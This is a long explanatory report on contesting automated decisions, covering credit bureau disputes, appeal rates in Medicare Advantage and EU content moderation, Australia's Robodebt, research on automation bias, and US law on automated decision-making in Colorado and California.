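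Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit reports. Her score fell by about 85 points. She told ProPublica that the drop made it impossible to buy a more accessible home for herself and her disabled father. She disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the dispute had come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

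Sheppard's evidence was about as good as a consumer can get, since it came from the company managing the loan. Yet by her account, the bureaus answered her complaint without addressing her documents.

### Thirty seconds an item

Staff numbers help explain how that can happen. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items, according to ProPublica. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or about 32 seconds per item for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. Ten minutes is hardly long enough to read a letter and compare it with an account history, but giving each item that much time would have taken nearly 3,200 workers.

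TransUnion's staff cannot have examined every item closely, so software must have processed a large share with little or no human attention. The true time per case is longer than this average implies, because a worker can judge several items in one dispute together and furnishers do part of the investigation. TransUnion has since added staff but would not tell ProPublica how many.

According to the NCLC, bureaus do little more than send the furnisher a dispute code and accept whatever answer comes back. Software can do this for a few cents, whereas comparing Sheppard's letter with the furnisher's records takes a person, or at least a system that can read both. Bureaus save money by deferring to the furnisher, and consumers bear most of the harm when the answer is wrong.

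The CFPB's suit against Experian rests largely on the allegation that the company routinely forwarded disputes and adopted the furnisher's answer, even when it had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable (CFPB, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*). According to the law firm Goodwin, the CFPB alleges in its complaint that Experian failed to tell furnishers about disputed information in more than two million cases and reinvestigated late on more than 100,000 occasions. The CFPB also alleges that some people received contradictory or unintelligible results.

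The CFPB also alleges that Experian often failed to recognise a deleted debt when a new furnisher reported it, as might happen after one collector sold it to another, and so put it back in the file. The FTC saw very little reappearance in its follow-up, but it was tracking a couple of hundred people from a single study.

Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. Judges twice dismissed some or all of the CFPB's claims because of time limits, but let the agency amend them. In October 2025 the court refused to dismiss the amended case, and in January 2026 it struck out some of Experian's defences. The two sides were still gathering evidence in July 2026, so no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

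Even a careful investigation may leave the consumer's main question unanswered. According to the NCLC, some federal courts excuse bureaus from resolving "legal" disputes, or disputes that do not concern something objective and verifiable. It cites a Florida case in which a thief had pleaded guilty to identity theft, yet the bureau and the card lender kept the debt on the victim's report and the court found neither liable. The NCLC argues that such rulings shift the burden of proof to consumers, when the statute places it on the bureaus.

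### Unfounded complaints and the filters against them

The bureaus reply that they receive large numbers of baseless complaints. Credit repair firms charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. Experian told the CFPB in a public comment that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate. The CFPB's current leadership largely agrees, and attributes the growth in complaints to credit repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that act as a person's agent, and businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information.

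Credit bureaus must delete items they cannot verify, which gives credit repair firms an incentive to dispute accurate entries. A firm that disputes every late payment on a client's report may get some true entries removed because the company that reported them answers too late or has lost its records. But ending the duty to delete would also hurt people who dispute entries in good faith.

The NCLC disputes this account of the growth and attributes the complaints to real errors and frustration with the dispute process. Neither side has measured how many complaints are unfounded. Credit reporting complaints rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. Errors are unlikely to have multiplied thirtyfold in that time, so most of the growth probably reflects a change in who complains and how often. The additional complaints could still be valid. If the FTC's estimate still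 holds, some ten million people have errors serious enough to affect what they pay for a loan, and most of them had never complained.

Credit bureaus use filters to pick out complaints sent by third parties. A third party may legally complain for someone if it has permission and discloses its role, so the filters are meant to catch third parties that hide their involvement. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a House of Representatives subcommittee found that the bureaus' systems were too broad and had dismissed legitimate concerns. TransUnion's postcard to Sheppard looks like such a mistake.

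One type of filter looks for shared wording. Goodwin summarises a January 2023 warning from the CFPB that credit bureaus' software was rejecting batches of complaints with common phrases and sentences, and that the bureaus would have to work out how to treat complaints drafted with ChatGPT. Such a filter could block honest complaints, because people often copy a sample letter from a regulator or an advice site. It could also let through 10,000 unfounded complaints from a firm that used a language model to word each one differently.

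### Complaints written or filed by AI

Shin, Kim and Shin found that complaints to the CFPB were more likely to win relief if they were written with the help of a language model. Wang et al. (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, cite a similar finding in their review of earlier work. A clearer account of the facts may make an error easier to recognise, which would particularly help people who write poorly or in a second language. Or companies may simply give way more often to complaints that sound professional. Companies label their own responses as relief, so a higher rate of relief does not show that more of the complaints were right.

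*The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer, offers a comparison with credit disputes. Among complaints written without a standard form, those flagged as AI-written had a median density of legal citations 51% higher than complaints from before AI writing tools existed. Extra citations give the reader more to check without making a claim stronger. On standard forms, the flagged complaints had slightly fewer citations than the earlier ones. A dispute form with specific questions might therefore limit unnecessary citations, though nobody has tested this on credit disputes.

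Federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes, according to a report by the legal data firm Lex Machina covered in Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* (2026). Lex Machina expects AI tools to prompt more suits.

Much less is known about agents that file complaints themselves. The CFPB said in its December 2025 report that "AI Agents" complicate the system and add to the demands on companies and government. In June 2026 it listed AI tools acting for individuals among the causes of the growth but gave no count. A person's agent could read three credit reports, spot an account that appears on only one, find the supporting letter in an inbox and send the dispute in a few minutes. That is roughly the help the FTC's study associates gave. The same agent could also dispute every negative entry each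 month at almost no cost. A bureau whose staff spend half a minute on each item would then have even less time for each, unless it automated more of the checking.

### The 2026 changes to the complaint portal

The CFPB has responded by making complaints harder to file. In January 2026 the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus, asked the CFPB to change the complaint system. One of its requests was for people to supply more personal information, such as their date of birth, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Moves to Protect Credit Reporting Companies*. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, reported that new warning notices appeared on the complaint portal on 4 February. People must now also attest that they have already disputed the matter with the credit bureau, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer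 Complaint Portal*.

In June the CFPB also announced that people who create an online account must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and that third parties must disclose their role. Companies received a new manual that standardises how they label their responses, which should make relief rates easier to compare. The CFPB is also considering a category that would let bureaus send back complaints from people who have not filed a dispute first, and another category for apparent abuse.

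Identity checks could reduce fraud, and an industry source quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* argued that real disputes were getting lost among false ones. But the NCLC objects that the extra steps add "friction" and will make some people with genuine errors give up, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

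Under the proposal to send complaints back, someone who has already filed a dispute could have their complaint returned for failing to do so, if the bureau's records decide the matter. In the CFPB's own data, about 90% of the people complaining about errors or failed investigations said they had already filed a dispute. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure matched or exceeded the consumers'. Some people may have claimed a dispute they never made, but differences this large between bureaus suggest that their records or definitions differ.

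In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing people's own accounts of their complaints, calling them "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences", according to ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026). Researchers had used those accounts to detect AI writing. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), for example, analyzed 687,241 of them from January 2022 to August 2024, before the steepest growth in complaints. Outsiders will now find it much harder to tell how much of that growth came from AI, or whether companies treat AI-written complaints differently.

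## What do appeals outside credit show, and does human review catch errors?

Outside credit, people who appeal usually win if someone reviews their case. In 2024, US Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about four in five of the treatment refusals that patients appealed. An appeals body for social media users in the EU recently disagreed with platforms in about three-quarters of the cases it could examine. These rates don't measure how often the original decisions were wrong, because most people never appeal. Human review doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In experiments, people often accept bad advice from software, though they do better when they have evidence of their own.

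### Refused treatment in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Expensive services, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay, usually need the insurer's approval in advance, known as prior authorisation. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research group KFF, gives the latest figures. Insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. In a partial refusal, an insurer might approve 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

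Under Medicare's rules, a patient or her doctor has 65 days to ask the insurer to reconsider a refusal. If the refusal was on medical grounds, a doctor who took no part in it must review it. The insurer has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours if a delay could seriously harm the patient. If it still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer.

Patients appealed 11.5% of the refusals in 2024, and insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals. Results varied widely between insurers. Kaiser's patients appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, while Centene's patients won 95.5% of theirs.

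KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal only because the first request lacked the right documents. The refusal could then have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had, though the patient still had to wait. Some insurers use AI to help review requests, but they report only totals to the government, so the figures do not show whether AI-assisted refusals were better or worse than others.

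### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests, patients appeal 10 of them, and the insurer reverses 8, a reversal rate of 80%. If the insurer decided all 10 appeals correctly, between 8 and 98 of the original refusals were wrong, because nobody has checked the 90 that patients didn't appeal.

More generally, if people appeal a share *a* of refusals and win a share *r* of those appeals, then between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*) of all refusals were wrong. This range is very wide when few people appeal.

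| | Example | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 4.1 million |
| Appealed | 10 | About 470,000 |
| Reversed | 8 | About 380,000 |
| Fewest wrong refusals | 8 (8%) | About 380,000 (9%) |
| Most wrong refusals | 98 (98%) | About 4 million (98%) |

The number of wrong first decisions could be below even the lower figure if some reversals were mistakes or relied on documents that the insurer had not seen the first time.

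The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone who could. A doctor with a strong case has more reason to spend an hour on the paperwork than one who expects to lose, which would push the reversal rate among appeals above the error rate among all decisions. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can.

Narrowing the range requires checking refusals that nobody appealed. The US health department's Office of Inspector General did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It reviewed a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had made in one week of June 2019 and found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that patients appealed. Treating the reversal rate as an error rate would have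 overestimated the problem about sixfold. Still, a 13% error rate across several million refusals affects many people, most of whom would not have appealed.

### Social media moderation in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets people complain directly to a platform that removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up something they reported. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions this way, and platforms had reversed 30% of them.

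Users can also go to one of eleven certified out-of-court bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, describes its procedure in its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). A user fills in a free online form, and the centre checks that it can handle the dispute. It then asks the platform for the disputed post or, if the account was suspended, the last post that led to the suspension. Its reviewers take human rights into account when they decide whether the platform followed its own rules. Decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026, and the centre has since cut its average by two weeks.

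Demand for appeals has grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026. More than 19,600 of them initially qualified for review, and reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). They overturned the platform's decision in 74% of those, up from 59% in the centre's previous report.

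The mix of disputes changed, so the rise does not necessarily mean that platforms got worse. Many more disputes were about scams that platforms had left up, and the centre found a breach in 86% of those cases. Scams explain only a small part of the rise, however, because the rate without them would still be about 71%.

A bigger problem is that platforms often don't send the centre the content. If a platform hasn't sent it after 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. The previous report gives a full breakdown of the centre's decisions.

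| Decision, April 2025 to March 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewers saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The platform sent no content and the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of the time, but most of those wins were default decisions, made without anyone outside the platform looking at what the user had posted. People with suspended accounts fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but reviewers saw the content in fewer than 150 and overturned about a third of those suspensions, a much lower rate than for other disputes. Counting default decisions as errors would therefore exaggerate how often platforms were wrong.

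Winning an appeal may not change anything, because the decisions do not bind the platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a Berlin appeals body where Eder and Russo work. The final outcome matched the body's decision in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta got what they wanted, compared with 69% at TikTok.

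An earlier experiment suggests that a stronger appeals system could also improve the first decisions. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a game that imitated content moderation. Adding an outside appeal made the platform players more accurate, but its rulings were binding, and complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won. Under the DSA, rulings are not binding and the fee is optional. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) explain in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that users can choose among appeals bodies, so competition has pushed the fees for users to zero. They argue that the bodies now have an incentive to take on as many cases as possible, since platforms pay whether they win or lose. They write from the perspective of an industry working group whose members pay those bills. A refundable fee would discourage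 some hopeless cases, but it would also discourage people who are short of money, and welfare claimants are among those who most need a way to appeal.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases, and individual appeals did not stop it. From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. When the two did not match and the person had not supplied payslips, the government spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

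The method fails for anyone whose income varies. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while she claims benefits. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight she was unemployed. All her data is accurate, so a right to correct data would not help her.

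She had to disprove the debt, often with payslips or bank statements from several years earlier. If that failed, she could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017 the department running the scheme said that about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing once they had explained the mismatch. Far fewer people appealed to the tribunal.

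People who did appeal could win without their case helping anyone else. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal and went on using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with similar debts could not easily learn of the ruling. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay an averaged debt.

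When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some may in fact have been overpaid benefits, but averaging could not establish that. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

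Abiri argues that a second look needs remedies that fix rules as well as individual outcomes. Robodebt supports his argument. Carney could cancel the debt in the case before him, but only a court case two years and eight months later ended the practice.

### Do reviewers correct software or defer to it?

Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 income mismatches a year. The automated system could send that many letters in a week, largely because it had removed the staff. Putting a person back in the process helps only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it "automation bias."

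*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) tested how people respond to biased AI recommendations in hiring. It asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. If an employer had asked these people to review a biased agent's shortlist, they would have approved it with very few corrections.

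Training may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with suggestions from a language model. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI. Half of them received deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions. They averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the group that saw only correct suggestions.

Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors but still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI's assessment. When the assessment was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

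People may defer to a person's advice as much as to a machine's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and compared how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no sign that people followed the algorithm more. Replacing an AI's recommendation with a colleague's might therefore not make a reviewer more sceptical.

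Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a working child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a computed risk score when they decide whether to investigate. A fault made the system show some wrong scores, and nobody told staff which ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In a later study of the same tool, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the score alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated. The workers' actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

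Overriding software can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied US judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% did better. An employer or insurer that counts overrides as proof of careful review could not tell reviewers who improve decisions from those who make them worse.

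Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the people, and to fall short when it was the AI. As models improve, a reviewer who only rereads the material the AI used may have less to add.

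### What improves a review

Unlike participants in many experiments, the Allegheny staff had independent evidence. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with what they already knew. A reviewer who sees only an agent's summary has little to check it against. If the landlord's agent from the earlier example reports that an applicant was evicted, its summary may look consistent even though the news story it relies on is about someone else. To find the error, the reviewer would have to open the story and compare it with the applicant's details.

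The order of the steps in a review also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide before seeing it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses its review software based on staff preference may end up with a weaker check.

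More time helps for a similar reason. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people given longer to decide were less anchored to the AI's answer. A credit bureau worker with about half a minute per disputed item would have little chance to move away from the furnisher's answer.

Most of these experiments tested people who saw advice while making a first decision. In an appeal, by contrast, the affected person can argue back and send new evidence, as Medicare patients' doctors do. That should make errors easier to spot, and it may partly explain why so many Medicare appeals succeed. But it can help only if the person knows enough about the decision to respond to it.

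## What rights does US law give people over automated decisions outside credit reports?

US law gives people no general right to an explanation or a human review when software makes or shapes a decision about them. Two job applicants are arguing that AI hiring scores are consumer reports, which would give applicants some protection under the FCRA. A Colorado law that directly addresses automated decisions applies from 1 January 2027. New California rules for businesses apply from the same day, but they cover fewer tools than Colorado's law, and some employers will not have to offer rejected applicants an appeal.

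### The attempt to bring hiring scores under the FCRA

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software assesses job applicants for large employers, in a California state court on 20 January 2026. They allege that Eightfold scraped personal data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*. They say that it built dossiers on applicants and scored each one from 0 to 5 for fit with a job. It also allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a human had read their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Both plaintiffs say that employers rejected them after Eightfold scored them. According to FindLaw, they also complain that applicants could not review or dispute the data.

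A consumer report does not have to concern debts. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold produces consumer reports because it gathers and evaluates information on applicants and sells the results to employers. They have to show that Eightfold skipped steps the FCRA requires, whereas a discrimination claim would require them to show that the software treated a protected group worse.

*When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fox Rothschild, suggests that courts might be less likely to treat a tool as a source of consumer reports if it only organises facts, such as job titles and employment dates, than if it judges a candidate's qualities. Eightfold's scoring reportedly considers "hireability", cultural similarity and resemblance to high-performing employees, so the plaintiffs' argument fits it fairly well.

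Eightfold responded publicly that it does not scrape social media, and that its platform uses data that candidates choose to share or its customers provide. If so, the company looks more like a contractor sorting an employer's own records. That may not be a complete defence, because evaluating information can be enough to bring a company under the FCRA.

*Sweet v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2015) may also help Eightfold. In that case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim that LinkedIn's lists of an applicant's possible references were consumer reports. The court reasoned in part that users had given LinkedIn their job histories in order to share them. But LinkedIn was listing former colleagues, whereas Eightfold allegedly grades the applicant, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other trial judges.

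*Kistler* is now before the same federal court. AI CERTs reports that Eightfold moved the case there on 2 March and had until 20 April to seek its dismissal. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December on whether the FCRA applies. If Eightfold loses and the violations were wilful, each class member could recover at least $100, or at least $100 million in total for a class of a million people.

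### What a ruling would mean for AI agents

Suppose a screening company's AI agent searches the web for an applicant, finds a news story about the fraud conviction of someone else with her name, and sends the employer a score of 1 out of 5. If the score is a consumer report, the employer must send her the FCRA's early notice and wait a reasonable time before rejecting her, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). She could dispute the conviction much as she would a wrong debt in a credit file, as long as the screening company had kept the news story along with the score.

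If the employer licensed the same agent and ran the search itself, the applicant would probably have none of these rights, like the applicant rejected by the landlord's own agent. An employer has an even stronger case that the Act doesn't cover it if it uses software only on its own data, such as application forms, interview notes and staff appraisals.

Many arrangements fall in between. For example, a software supplier might run the agent on its own servers and follow the employer's instructions, but use a model it has improved with other customers' data. The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on such suppliers, so courts will have to decide without it, and *Kistler* may be one of the first cases in which they do.

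Even a complete win for the plaintiffs would do little about poor judgments, because an applicant would find it very hard to prove that a score of 2 out of 5 for cultural fit is inaccurate.

### Which decisions Colorado's law covers

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, and a federal court put enforcement on hold in April 2026, according to the National Law Review. In May, the legislature replaced it with a law that drops those duties and focuses on telling people about decisions and letting them respond. The new law passed 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

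The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to "consequential decisions" in seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It covers refusals, and worse prices or terms that are likely to seriously limit someone's access. It applies to companies of any size.

The law applies even if software doesn't make the decision itself, as long as its output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If an AI agent ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the agent has materially influenced the decisions about the other 180, even though it never rejected anyone.

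The law excludes software that summarises or organises information for a human, as long as it does not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. An agent might summarise a ten-page application and leave out the applicant's most relevant job. If the recruiter rejected her because of the omission, the employer could argue that the agent had drawn no inference about her.

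The Colorado law clearly covers someone whom an employer's agent rejects. It probably doesn't cover a claimant whom an insurer's agent flags for possible fraud, because it excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology and treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms. Hospitals, doctors and health insurers covered by federal health privacy law are also largely exempt, except when they act as employers. The law doesn't help a shopper whose own agent buys the wrong laptop, who has to rely on payment law instead.

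### What a refused person gets in Colorado

A company must tell people that it uses such software before the software influences a decision. It can do this with a prominent public notice, such as a link near an application's submit button. The company need not describe in the notice how the software will assess a particular person.

If the decision goes against her, the company has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. It must also explain her rights and how she can ask for more information, including the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The company has to provide this further information only as far as the developer has supplied the necessary details. It may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so.

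The statute does not expressly require disclosure of the main reasons for a decision, as the ECOA does for credit. An employer might write only that its software "ranked your application below those we took forward, using information about your employment", which would not tell the applicant what to check. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, raised this problem in a comment on the state's draft rules, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. In Thornhill's example, the software credits an applicant with four months of relevant experience when the job requires twelve. If she knows that, she can check whether the four months is wrong, whether the employer applied the requirement properly, or whether it overlooked equivalent experience.

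Someone who is refused can ask how to obtain her data and have factual errors corrected. The law does not require the company to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the software wrongly lists her as out of work for two years, she can have that corrected. If she really was out of work and only the software's conclusion from that is unfair, the correction right does not help.

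She may also ask for human review, whether or not the data contained errors. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. A reviewer who has to read the application itself could notice a job that the agent's summary left out.

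However, a company has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the statute does not define that phrase. A small landlord who rejected three tenants could hardly claim that reviewing those decisions is unreasonable. An employer with 50,000 applicants for a few hundred jobs might say it cannot afford to review thousands of rejections, even though it uses the software because it has so many applicants. If courts or regulators accept that argument, the right will be weakest where companies rely on software most.

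Reviews can also be slow. According to AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), comments from a lenders' association, the draft rules follow California's limits for responding to requests, which allow 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to answer it. An applicant who hears from the employer 30 days after her rejection and asks for a review the same day could wait until 75 days after the rejection for an answer, and the statute does not require the employer to keep the job open.

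### Who enforces it

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights. A person whose request goes unanswered can complain to the state but cannot sue the company under this law. She keeps any other claim she has, for example under anti-discrimination law.

Before taking action, the attorney general must give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix seems possible. Companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period, and the provision expires on 1 January 2030. A fix may come too late for the person who complained. For example, an employer could start sending proper explanations within the 60 days, but long after filling the job she applied for.

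The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of an extra full-time employee. With so little money, the state will probably have to focus on companies that harm many people and not pursue most individual complaints. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many grace periods it has offered, which will at least show whether the office is enforcing the law.

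### The fight over Colorado's rules

The statute leaves much of the detail to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal comments until 13 July and published a draft on 11 August. It released a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. The office does not appear to have issued final rules by early December, which leaves companies less than a month to read them before the law applies.

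Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that the August draft proposed two tests for the public to choose between for when software materially influences a decision. The choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. Crenshaw (2026) describes the October version in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants it narrower. That draft presumes that the software's output materially influenced the decision if the output is about the person, the decision-maker has looked at it, and the decision agrees with it. The company can rebut this, for instance by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information.

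Crenshaw correctly objects that a recruiter's agreement with the software does not prove that it influenced her, because a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion for her own reasons. But the company can keep notes of those reasons, while the applicant cannot know how the recruiter decided. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, as long as companies that do review applications carefully can realistically meet it.

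The Chamber and the draft's authors also disagree about how much a refused person should learn.

| Issue | October draft, as Crenshaw describes it | What the Chamber wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of data | Name each one, including particular data brokers, courts and social media companies | Give categories, such as "public records" |
| Scores and rankings | Provide them to a person who asks for her data | Provide only the categories of data behind them |
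| Data that someone else holds | List every third party that holds it, within 15 days | Name only the direct supplier, within 45 days |
| Start date | 1 January 2027, with enforcement focused on "egregious and intentional violations" | At least 12 months after final rules, or a grace period or staged start |

Companies may struggle to trace data through several brokers, and knowing their exact scores might help people cheat a fraud model. But if companies disclosed only the categories of their sources, errors would be very difficult to correct. If the bank had told Julie Miller only that it used "consumer reporting agencies", she would have had to work out which one had mixed up her file.

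Crenshaw also writes that the statute requires only a trained human reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the draft goes too far by requiring more. But the statute's definition also requires other things, including review of primary evidence and access to the factors behind the output.

Other business groups, from both banking and technology, complained about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) had earlier asked for a higher threshold for material influence, citing California's for comparison.

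Advocacy groups pushed the other way. In July, EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the state to use its rules to close loopholes in the statute. EPIC reports that in October they welcomed the revised draft as a step forward but warned that companies could use some of its provisions to evade their responsibilities. For people challenging a decision, Thornhill's requests included reasons specific to that decision, protection from avoidable harm during a review, and records, made at the time, of what a human decision-maker actually considered.

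### California's rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, issued California's rules. CPPA announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) that businesses using automated technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules with Colorado's. California's leave out nonprofits and most small businesses, applying only to for-profit companies that have about $28 million or more in yearly revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. They cover housing, education, employment, health care and financial services, but not insurance or public benefits. They also cover opportunities for independent contractors, according to JD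 Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*, whereas Colorado's employment provisions cover only jobs that create or may create an employer-employee relationship. A delivery driver who works as a contractor could therefore have rights in California that she would lack in Colorado.

The largest difference is how human involvement affects whether the law applies. California's rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves a rejection after a few seconds should not meet this test, but an applicant cannot see how long the recruiter spent. A recruiter who does meet the test may still follow the software nearly every time, as participants in hiring experiments have done.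 The applicant then has no rights under California's rules, even though the software in effect made the decision. Colorado's law would probably cover the same decision.

When California's rules apply, they give a person more information than Colorado's statute does. Before using the software, the business must explain what kinds of personal information affect the output and how it will use that output. Afterwards, the person can ask what the output was, how the software processed her information to produce it, and how the business used it. The rules do not mention correction, but California's privacy law gives people a separate right to correct personal information.

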